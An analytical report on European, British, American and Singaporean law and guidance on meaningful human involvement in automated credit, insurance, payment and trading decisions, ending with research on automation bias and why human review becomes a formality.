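The best-known ruling on token human involvement comes from outside finance. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether people had really made the decisions to deactivate several drivers whom Uber suspected of fraud. Uber said that employees on a specialist team had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber hadn't shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, so the deactivations counted as automated decisions.

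The dispute concerned fraud, the most common reason banks block customers without warning. The court also expected Uber to show what its employees had contributed, which can't be seen from a log of approvals alone.

In a much larger case, the Dutch authority announced on 21 August 2026 that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, as Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the investigation to complaints from 171 French drivers. The fine is almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover for 2025, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed,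 so the findings may not stand.

The French authority worked on the case with the Dutch one, and its account, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". That made the case easier to decide than the 2023 one, in which the court had to judge whether some employees' work counted as human intervention. The 2026 case is more informative about which effects are significant, because the Dutch authority counted even temporary suspensions as significant decisions, since a suspended driver earns nothing. A bank that freezes a self-employed customer's only account for a week on suspicion of fraud should expect a similar argument.

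Two German fines in finance are often mentioned in this context, but they punished companies for failing to explain automated credit card refusals adequately, not for lacking a human reviewer. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a statement by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, describes a fine of €492,000 on a financial company whose algorithm had turned down several applicants despite their good credit standing. When they asked why, the company didn't explain adequately. It accepted the fine, which the commissioner had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and improved its process. BlnBDI's *Computer sagt Nein* (2023) announces the Berlin commissioner's fine of €300,000 on a bank for a similar lack of transparency about an automated card refusal.

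Explanations are easier to police than reviews. An applicant can send a useless explanation letter to the regulator, but has no way of knowing whether the officer clicked "confirm" without reading.

### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The regulator describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

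A British lender can now refuse loans automatically on the basis of its legitimate interests, meaning its own business reasons weighed against the applicant's interests. It no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract. Stricter conditions remain for special category data, such as health data. Under the new text in the UK GDPR's chapter on the *Rights of the data subject*, a firm can base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law requires the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. A life insurer that sets premiums from medical questionnaires therefore gains much less from the reform than a card issuer.

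The same text puts the idea behind the token-gesture test into statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers may set out in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

Until they do, the fullest interpretation is the draft guidance of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making) expects the person to:

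- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do all of this in every case, before the firm applies the decision to anyone. The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks because, if a manager samples one decision in twenty, the other nineteen have had no human involvement. An employee who only types in the data doesn't count as taking part, and neither do the people who design the system, since they finished their work before the applicant applied.

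The draft also separates decisions from the mere application of rules. When a shop accepts some types of payment card and rejects others, a human has made the decision in advance and the till carries it out. The electrician's bank can't say the same about its 8% line, even though managers chose it, because the software first has to evaluate her personal data to place her above or below the line. The ICO looks for that kind of evaluation when it tests whether something is a decision.

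By these criteria, the bank's evening batch of approvals is solely automated, except for the few that the credit manager opens. UK law may allow this if the safeguards are in place. The firm must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British lender therefore has less to gain from pretending that a person was involved than an EU lender, which might otherwise have no lawful ground for the decision.

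ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes "human involvement", which happens while the firm is making the decision, from "human intervention", which is a review that the affected person requests afterwards. The requirements for the reviewer are almost the same, but in an intervention he must also consider any new evidence the person supplies. If the electrician sends her tax return, he can't rely only on the accounting feed. The firm has a month to act, or three if the request is complex. The ICO also suggests that firms study the results of these reviews, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system.

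The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions is still a draft. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation ended on 29 May 2026 and the ICO promised a final version for the summer. On 30 September the ICO's functions passed to a new body, the Information Commission, whose online advertising report of 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027.

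The draft may require more than many firms now do. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### A right to a person in consumer credit

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so lenders and applicants can dispute whether it applies. The EU's new consumer credit directive, Directive 2023/2225, avoids this dispute because its Article 18 gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Applicants have this right even if an officer read the whole file as well as using a score.

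Under the directive, the right to human intervention allows consumers to obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, to express their point of view, and to request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. The lender must tell consumers about this right. If it refuses an application, it must say whether the assessment relied on automated processing and how to contest the result.

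The rules apply from 20 November 2026 through national laws, so details will differ between countries. They cover most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages, and protect only people who borrow for private purposes. Our electrician wants a van for her business, so she would probably have to rely on the GDPR, while her neighbour who borrows €12,000 for a family car gets the stronger right.

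Like any review on request, this one will mostly help people who already suspect a mistake. The Working Party requires the reviewer to have authority and competence, but the directive's description of the review includes no similar requirement. A lender could meet the directive's wording by having a junior employee run the application through the same model again, although national law or a court may well require more.

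### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates systems rather than individual decisions. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk. One entry covers AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishes their credit score. Another covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance, but not in motor or home insurance.

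The credit entry has an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The reason is easy to see, since a fraud filter has to act within a second or two and mandatory review would make it useless. But the exception depends on the system's purpose, regardless of how much harm the system can do.

A system on the list can still escape the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. Norbury might hope to use this for its drafting tool. The escape route closes, however, whenever the system profiles natural persons, which means that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation. A tool that copies figures into a template may qualify. One that writes about an individual borrower's reliability probably won't. The scoring model profiles everyone it scores, so having an officer sign each decision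 doesn't take it out of the category. (Some of the simplest statistical scorecards may fall outside the Act altogether, depending on whether they meet its definition of an AI system.)

For high-risk systems, Article 14 addresses the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. In proportion to the circumstances, the people assigned to the task must be able to:

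- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These abilities resemble causal power and epistemic access, two of the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Article 14 does not directly address whether the person is too tired or gets a bonus for closing files.

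Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could cover workload, since an officer with too many files to check lacks support even if he has the training and authority the Act requires. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Banks can meet some of the monitoring and record-keeping duties by following the governance rules that already bind them. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer, and has both sets of duties.

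Neither article requires a person to approve each output. A bank could let its model decide small loans by itself while trained staff watch the results and have the power to stop the model. Article 14 permits this kind of oversight, known as human-on-the-loop, if it suits the risk.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring model before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore stay outside Articles 14 and 26 for some time.

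### Which European law covers which decision

The three EU laws overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. The table shows how they apply to typical decisions by an EU bank or insurer. The GDPR column covers cases where no person takes a meaningful part in the decision.

| Decision | GDPR Article 22 | Consumer credit directive | AI Act high-risk duties, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
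| Refusing a consumer a car loan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing the electrician her van loan | Yes | Probably not, as the loan is for business | Yes |
| Refusing a loan to a limited company | No | No | No |
| Setting a life insurance premium | Yes, if the effect is significant | No | Yes |
| Setting a motor insurance premium | Yes, if the effect is significant | No | No |
| Freezing a customer's account on suspicion of fraud | Probably | No | No |
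| Releasing a payment held by a fraud filter | Doubtful | No | No |
| Buying securities for the bank itself | No | No | No |

The release of held payments stands out because nobody can reverse an instant payment. The AI Act treats fraud detection leniently, which benefits Norbury's release agent. Article 22 also fits poorly, because sending the money is what the customer asked for, even if a criminal tricked her into asking. Other rules on payments and security still apply, but none of these three laws guarantees that a person can step in.

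### The United States

No general federal law gives American loan applicants the right to have a person make the decision or review a refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognises both statistically sound credit scoring systems and "judgmental" ones, in which people weigh the application, and a lender may use either. The lender must not discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age (with narrow exceptions for age), and a refused applicant is entitled to specific reasons.

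The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a right to dispute errors in a credit bureau's file, and the bureau must investigate the dispute. That would help the electrician if the bureau had wrongly recorded a missed payment, but it wouldn't clearly help if the error were in an income figure from an accounting feed. A refusal letter that cites "insufficient income" might alert her to the error, and she could ring the bank, but no federal rule would oblige anyone there to reopen the case.

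Some states go further. In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making, including in lending. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is close to the European test. However, California's privacy law exempts personal information that falls under the federal financial privacy statute, so the rules cover less of a bank's lending than they appear to. American supervisors also have expectations about human approval, but these come from risk-management guidance and give the applicant no right to a reviewer.

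### Was a person involved, and can people oversee the system?

Article 22 and its British successor focus on whether a person took a meaningful part in a particular decision, while the AI Act focuses on whether people can effectively oversee a system. A bank can therefore have effective oversight of a system without meaningful human involvement in a particular decision, or the reverse.

Suppose a lender decides small loans automatically. Its analysts sample one decision in twenty, compare refusal rates across occupations and can suspend the model within minutes. The other nineteen decisions are still solely automated, so the lender needs a legal ground for them and must offer those applicants a review on request. It may still be well placed to comply with Articles 14 and 26, because its analysts would probably notice if the model refused too many self-employed people.

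At another lender, officers read every file carefully and sometimes disagree with the score, so Article 22 doesn't apply to those decisions. But nobody tracks the model's results, and an officer who finds the same fault in five files has nobody to report it to. The lender would struggle to show that it monitors the system as Article 26 requires.

The two approaches also create different incentives. Under Article 22, a bank that can point to a person's involvement avoids both the prohibition and the duties attached to its exceptions. As under the OCC's tiers, this gives the bank a reason to add a signature and overstate the signer's role. The bank has no comparable incentive under the AI Act, because credit scoring remains high-risk regardless of how many people sign off.

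In practice, the tests may converge. A draft of the Dutch guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), already draws on Article 14 of the AI Act to clarify the purpose of human intervention under the GDPR. Both bodies of law describe what reviewers should know and be able to do, but neither sets a minimum share of errors reviewers must catch.

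## What do supervisors and standards bodies ask for on thresholds, explanations and oversight?

Supervisors and standards bodies have filled some gaps in the laws on human involvement. Their texts cover the limits at which an AI system must stop, the explanations that must accompany its output, and the people who oversee it. Most describe a process and let each firm choose its own numbers.

The texts also differ in legal force. Some are binding law, and a firm that breaks them can be fined or sued. Others are guidance, in which a supervisor describes what it expects or considers good practice. Technical standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them.

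### Safety thresholds

A safety threshold is a limit that a firm sets in advance, such as an error rate, an amount or a confidence level, beyond which a system must stop or hand over to a person. The electrician's bank uses thresholds when it sends applications with scores between 4% and 8% to an officer. It could add another that suspends the model if refusals of self-employed applicants rise suddenly.

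The main American text on statistical models such as credit scores is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) on 17 April to replace guidance from 2011. It describes how a bank compares a model's predictions with actual outcomes. If the errors persistently exceed the bank's "established performance thresholds", the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The agencies do not suggest figures for these thresholds.

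That leaves banks a wide choice of thresholds. Suppose a model gives 2,000 approved borrowers an average default probability of 3%, so the bank expects 60 defaults. If defaults were independent of each other, the standard deviation would be about eight, and a total above 75 would be a fairly strong sign that the model underestimates risk. One bank might investigate at 75 and another only at 120, twice the predicted number. Both would have an established threshold. The stricter bank will get some false alarms, because defaults cluster in recessions, but the other may lend on a bad model for years. Neither threshold would catch a wrongful refusal like the electrician's, because the comparison includes only approved borrowers.

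The American guidance also has little force, because the agencies write that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they may still act if poor management of models breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and refer banks to their own risk management for such tools, which include Norbury's drafting tool and release agent. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and said that a request for information on banks' use of AI would follow.

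In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, sets out the bank supervisor's expectations in five principles. It covers only firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so many small lenders fall outside it. A firm's board should decide how much model risk to accept, including limits on how staff may use models, and the firm again chooses the numbers.

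The EU's AI Act is binding but no more specific. From December 2027, Article 15 will require high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which providers will have to declare in the instructions for use. A bank that buys a scoring model can then compare the declared level with the model's accuracy on its own applicants. Under Article 9, providers must also test their systems against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. Otherwise, a provider could look at the results first and pick a threshold its system passes.

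Supervisors can reasonably decline to set numerical limits. A 2% error rate is tolerable in a card fraud filter, where a phone call can correct a mistake, but much less so in a model that refuses mortgages. Without a set number, however, a firm can satisfy most of these texts with a lax limit, so an auditor should check that a limit exists and ask who chose it and on what evidence.

### Limits that stop a trading algorithm

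EU rules on algorithmic trading are far more concrete. They are binding, and they apply whether or not the algorithm uses AI. The main provisions are Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's principal law on investment services, and Delegated Regulation 2017/589. An investment firm must check orders against several limits before they reach the market:

- a price collar, which blocks orders outside a set price range;
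- a maximum value for an order;
- a maximum volume for an order;
- a maximum number of messages that place, change or cancel orders.

The firm must also limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. When the algorithm reaches that limit, the system disables it until a designated employee turns it back on. Staff may submit an order that the controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances, and only after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. The firm needs a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Its compliance staff must have access to that function or be able at all times to reach someone who does.

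The regulation requires monitoring alerts to appear within five seconds of the event, and the firm must test its systems with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. But the firm chooses the size of the largest order it will allow.

A trading error at Citigroup's London business shows the difference between a limit that blocks an order and one that only warns. In May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked part of it, but the trader was able to dismiss a pop-up alert without reading all the warnings in it, and the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. British regulators fined the firm about £62 million in 2024 and criticised the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole order. A person made the original mistake, but an oversized order from an AI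 system would have met the same controls.

The OCC's framework for examiners, which is not legally binding, applies a similar idea to AI agents. The National Law Review lists circuit breakers, rate limits and restricted permissions among the safeguards banks should consider, because an agent may do harm without any technical fault. According to Morrison Foerster, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.

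Norbury's release agent has a limit of €2,000 per payment, but nothing limits how many payments it releases. Suppose it normally releases 60 of the 100 payments that the filter holds each day. Norbury could suspend the agent after 20 releases in a row, until a named analyst restarts it. If a faulty update made the agent release everything, this rule would stop it after it had released about €18,000, compared with €90,000 over a full day. If the payments are independent, the rule would suspend a correctly working agent about once every two years.

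### Explaining a refusal to the customer

Explainability is the degree to which the reasons for an output can be given in a form that the reader can use and check, so one document rarely serves every reader. A refused customer needs to know enough to correct a mistake, contest the decision or improve her chances next time. A reviewer needs to see whether the recommendation fits the case before the decision letter goes out. A validator, who tests the model independently of its developers, needs to know how it behaves across thousands of cases and where it is likely to fail.

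American law has detailed rules on how lenders explain credit refusals to customers. Regulation B is binding and covers both business and consumer loans. Under it, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must be specific and must be the principal ones. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

The official commentary on the regulation describes ways to find the principal reasons when a lender uses a points-based scorecard. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. Suppose the electrician gets 10 points for income, 50 for repayment history and 18 for years in business, while those who just passed averaged 35, 52 and 25. Her largest shortfall is 25 points for income, followed by 7 for years in business, so the lender would give those two reasons. More complex models don't award separate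 points, so lenders have to estimate how much each factor contributed, and different methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

The bank doesn't have to explain to the electrician how or why a factor counted against her. If she reads "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", one of the reasons on the regulation's sample form, she might conclude that the bank wants customers who earn more. She couldn't tell from that reason that the bank has the wrong figure for her income.

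An explanation that meets the EU's standard could be more useful to her. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025, concerned a woman whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit information, had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Austrian courts had to work out what that meant.

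The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

For the electrician, such an explanation might read, "With a yearly income of €44,000 instead of €11,000, your estimated risk of default would have been 3% instead of 9%, and the system would have recommended approval." She earns €44,000, so she would notice the mistake at once. She might not notice it if the bank instead described another change that would also have led to approval, such as a smaller loan.

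The Court also limited the use of trade secrecy, the reason SCHUFA had given for withholding its method. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must hand the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

Because this right concerns automated decisions in the sense of Article 22, it may not help an applicant whose file an officer really considered. Article 86 of the AI Act covers more of those cases and will bind deployers of most high-risk systems, including credit scoring. If a decision based on such a system's output significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Article 86 right still applies when an officer is involved, but only where EU law doesn't already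 provide an equivalent one. Applicants probably can't rely on it before the rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027.

### What reviewers and validators need to see

Fewer texts deal with the reviewer's explanation. Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. In interviews published by The Business Times, Ruta Merkeviciute of the European Banking Authority (EBA) said that bankers should always be able to explain to customers and regulators how outcomes are reached, and that more complex models increase the need for human controls. In the 2025 draft of its guidelines, Singapore's MAS asked for high-impact models to have explanations that people can understand, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*.

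An explanation can be easy to understand and still mislead the reviewer. If the officer's screen shows "Main reason: low income", it correctly describes the model's calculation but makes the faulty income figure look like an established fact. To check the figure, he would need to know its source and the period it covers, and preferably see the tax return beside it. Testing whether an explanation would help him notice a wrong recommendation is better than testing whether he understands it. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to this test, because it requires that the people who oversee a system be able to detect anomalies.

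The Federal Reserve and other American agencies describe "effective challenge" by validators as critical analysis from experts who can question a model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have the standing to get it changed. The agencies accept that evaluating the theory behind some models may be impractical, in which case validators can use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. Under SS1/23, British banks can consider a model's explainability when they rate its complexity, and that rating helps determine how closely validators examine the model.

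The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that, at meetings in late 2025, several participants from regulated firms said this traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable as generative and agentic systems spread. They argued that understanding how inputs lead to outputs was no longer a tenable or fully effective basis for validating increasingly complex models, and that risk managers should put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Regulated firms have an interest in lighter validation, but the argument is still plausible for a tool that summarises documents, since a validator can compare the summaries with the originals. It is much less convincing for credit refusals. However well a model performs in tests, the lender must still tell each refused applicant why, and it can't do that reliably if nobody knows how the applicant's data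 affected the result.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates insurance supervision in the EU, said in its August 2025 opinion on AI governance that insurers should adapt explanations to the people who receive them. So a customer who asks about her motor premium should get a simpler explanation than an auditor would.

### Human oversight in the United States

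The OCC's framework of November 2026 contains the most detailed American account of what a reviewer needs. According to the National Law Review's summary, a reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, modify or halt the system's actions. A bank should not reduce the role to "a nominal click", a phrase quoted in Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026). Steptoe adds that, for autonomous systems, staff may need to be able to suspend the system promptly, restrict its permissions and contain the effects of its errors.

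This list, like Article 14 of the AI Act, overlaps with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out. "Capacity" may also cover workload, since Morrison Foerster's summary includes operating volume among the factors that may determine how much human involvement a use needs.

The framework has little legal force. It is a resource for examiners, and the OCC states that it sets no supervisory expectations for banks. When examiners find a weakness, the formal demand that a bank fix it is called a "matter requiring attention". According to Crowell & Moring, since 2 November 2026 the OCC and the FDIC can issue one only if the bank has actually broken a banking-related law or followed an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk, so departing from the framework is not enough on its own.

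If officers at a national bank confirmed every decline without reading it, an examiner could raise the issue, but to issue a formal demand, the examiner would have to connect the practice to a violation, such as discrimination, or to a material financial risk. A material financial risk would often be hard to show, because wrongful refusals greatly harm applicants but usually threaten the bank's finances very little.

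Banks still have a reason to keep evidence of oversight, because a system's risk tier may depend on it. Crowell & Moring's tier table gives "internal document summarization for credit memos" as an example of Tier 3, where a person must review the output. Norbury's drafting tool might belong in Tier 3 rather than Tier 2 if it only summarises. To justify the lower-risk tier, the bank would need records of what reviewers approved and changed.

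Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November 2026. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), which relies on the group's own material, reports three main objections.

One objection is that the framework doesn't address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. The OCC could reply that Regulation B already requires specific reasons and that the framework leaves banks' legal duties unchanged. The framework also includes explainability among its tiering factors. But Regulation B allows reasons as uninformative as the one the electrician received, so the objection has some merit.

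The group also says that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. That criticism seems partly right. In Morrison Foerster's summary, the board and senior management "may" set a risk appetite for AI and identify accountable executives, which gives them a role but makes it sound optional.

Better Markets finds the framework inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC tells examiners not to treat it as one and says that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it, yet the governance section mentions such an appetite. These statements are compatible, since a bank may define one without being required to, but they leave it unclear whether a bank should set limits specifically for AI.

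### Human oversight in Singapore and Europe

Singapore's supervisor, MAS, has gone further by addressing its expectations directly to firms. Its guidelines of 7 October 2026 are not law, and breaking them is not an offence, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risk. Firms should meet the expectations on board and senior management responsibilities, and on identifying AI systems and assessing their risks, from 7 October 2027. The controls on the systems themselves follow by 7 October 2028 (The Straits Times gives 8 October, but The Business Times and Digital Policy Alert both give 7 October). According to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026), these controls include explainability, human oversight and testing.

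The draft guidelines were unusually specific about reviewers' weaknesses. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* reports that, under the draft, human oversight should account for automation bias and decision fatigue, and firms should document interventions. Firms should check these details against the final guidelines before basing procedures on them.

In the EU, the EBA has so far relied mainly on existing rules. Its 2020 guidelines on loan origination, which national supervisors must follow or explain why they don't, already cover automated credit models. Under them, lenders should have quantitative limits and procedures for overriding a model and escalating cases. In the interviews of May 2026, Merkeviciute said that the EBA had been meeting national authorities to ensure that bankers adequately oversee the processes they hand to AI, including routine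 work in middle and back offices. It also wants supervisors across the EU to have playbooks for the risks. These remarks indicate what supervisors may ask about, but they create no duties.

EIOPA's 2025 opinion is guidance to national insurance supervisors on how to apply existing insurance law to AI. It covers systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, such as those used for motor insurance pricing and most claims handling. Under the opinion, insurers should arrange human oversight throughout a system's life, assign responsibility for it and train the staff involved, in proportion to the risk. An insurer's life pricing model may therefore fall under the binding Act and its motor pricing model under the advisory opinion, even if the same team runs both.

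The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good practice on 19 October 2026 and proposed no new rules. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the examples include meaningful human oversight rather than a box-ticking exercise. The regulator also found that some firms had deployed AI tools before they had clear governance. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions.

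Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop. This makes sense for an agent that acts faster than anyone can approve its actions, because a named executive can still decide its limits and its staffing. But accountability works mostly through the consequences that follow a failure, so customers also need a person or an automatic limit that can stop a payment before their money is gone.

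### What the voluntary standards add

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, describes a management system for AI. An organisation that follows it sets a policy, assesses risks and its systems' effects on people, decides what to measure, audits itself and corrects what it finds. An outside auditor can certify how the organisation manages AI, but the certificate doesn't show that any particular credit model is accurate or that loan officers catch its errors. For human oversight, the standard is mainly useful for making somebody responsible for checking, at planned intervals, whether controls still work.

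In January 2023 NIST, the American standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework, which has no certification scheme. The framework groups its recommended outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under the outcomes that directly concern oversight, an organisation should define, assess and document its human oversight processes, and have a way to disengage or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. The framework doesn't prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so it too leaves the threshold to the firm.

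A version for the financial sector, also voluntary, followed in February 2026, when the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, developed it with financial firms. The framework turns NIST's general outcomes into 230 control objectives, and a questionnaire on how far a firm has adopted AI helps it work out which ones apply. Auditors can compare evidence with a control objective more easily than with a broad principle, but a firm can still tick off the objectives mechanically.

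### Requirements that can be tested

An auditor can test terms such as "appropriate" and "meaningful" only by linking them to something a firm can produce or demonstrate. The tests below are suggestions, and none of the issuing bodies prescribes them in this form.

| What the firm should have | Source and status | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Performance thresholds, with action when a model breaches them | US model risk guidance; guidance | Take the last breach and find out who acted, when and how |
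| A declared level of accuracy | AI Act, Article 15; binding from December 2027 | Compare the declared figure with results on the bank's own recent cases |
| Limits that block orders, and a kill function | EU algorithmic trading rules; binding | In a test environment, submit an oversized order, then cancel all open orders |
| Specific, principal reasons for refusing credit | Regulation B; binding | Recalculate the main factors for a sample of refusals and compare them with the letters |
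| An intelligible account of how personal data led to an automated result | GDPR, Article 15; binding | Ask people outside the bank to read the explanation and say what would have changed the result |
| Reviewers with expertise, information, authority and capacity | OCC framework; resource for examiners | Enter an override on a test case and see whether it takes effect; divide reviewers' hours by their cases |
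| Documented interventions | MAS draft of 2025; check against the final guidelines, which are guidance | Trace a sample of interventions to the customer's final outcome |
| A way to deactivate a system | NIST framework; voluntary | Ask the staff on duty, without warning, to switch off a test copy, and time them |

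## Why does human review turn into a formality?

A bank can satisfy most of these requirements on paper while its officers sign whatever the model recommends. This happens partly because of how people pay attention and partly because of how the bank arranges the work. Researchers have run experiments on lending, but much of what they know about the causes comes from aviation, medicine and laboratory tasks.

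### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, according to the summary of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit software. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as the officer did when he confirmed the electrician's decline. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, an investigator may never open the account of a money launderer whom the bank's software rated low-risk.

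Complacency is the related habit of monitoring a system less closely because it has worked well so far. A 2010 research review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Practice alone didn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The AI Act expects overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may do little to prevent it.

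In some recent experiments, people abandoned a correct judgement fairly rarely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then received an AI system's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer on whether the figure was above 25%. The AI was right in 29 of those cases and wrong in 38, so the experts went from a correct judgement to a wrong one in about 7% of all assessments. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that the rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was below 10% in both groups.

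These figures are less reassuring than they look. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the experts must have followed a larger share of the wrong advice. Participants in both experiments also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas loan officers usually see the recommendation first and may never form their own judgement.

Even if the officer reads the whole file, he reads it with the model's number in mind. Psychologists call the influence of such a number anchoring. In a 1987 study, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents visit a house in Tucson, Arizona, and gave them identical information about it except for the asking price. Agents who saw a higher asking price valued the house more highly, yet few named that price among their main considerations. A displayed credit score could have the same effect. An officer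 who has just read "9%" may see the electrician's uneven monthly income as a warning sign, but after reading "3%" he might think it normal for someone self-employed.

### Errors that rarely appear

Suppose one in every hundred of a model's recommendations is wrong. An officer who approves every recommendation without reading the file is right 99 times out of 100. A colleague who spends 12 minutes reading each file needs 20 hours, on average, to reach one error, and he may still miss it. Improving the model makes his job duller, because at one error in 200 he would need 40 hours.

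In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested how a target's rarity affects people's ability to find it. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Reading a loan file differs from looking for a familiar shape, so the percentages won't carry over, but loan reviewers probably also miss more errors when errors are rare.

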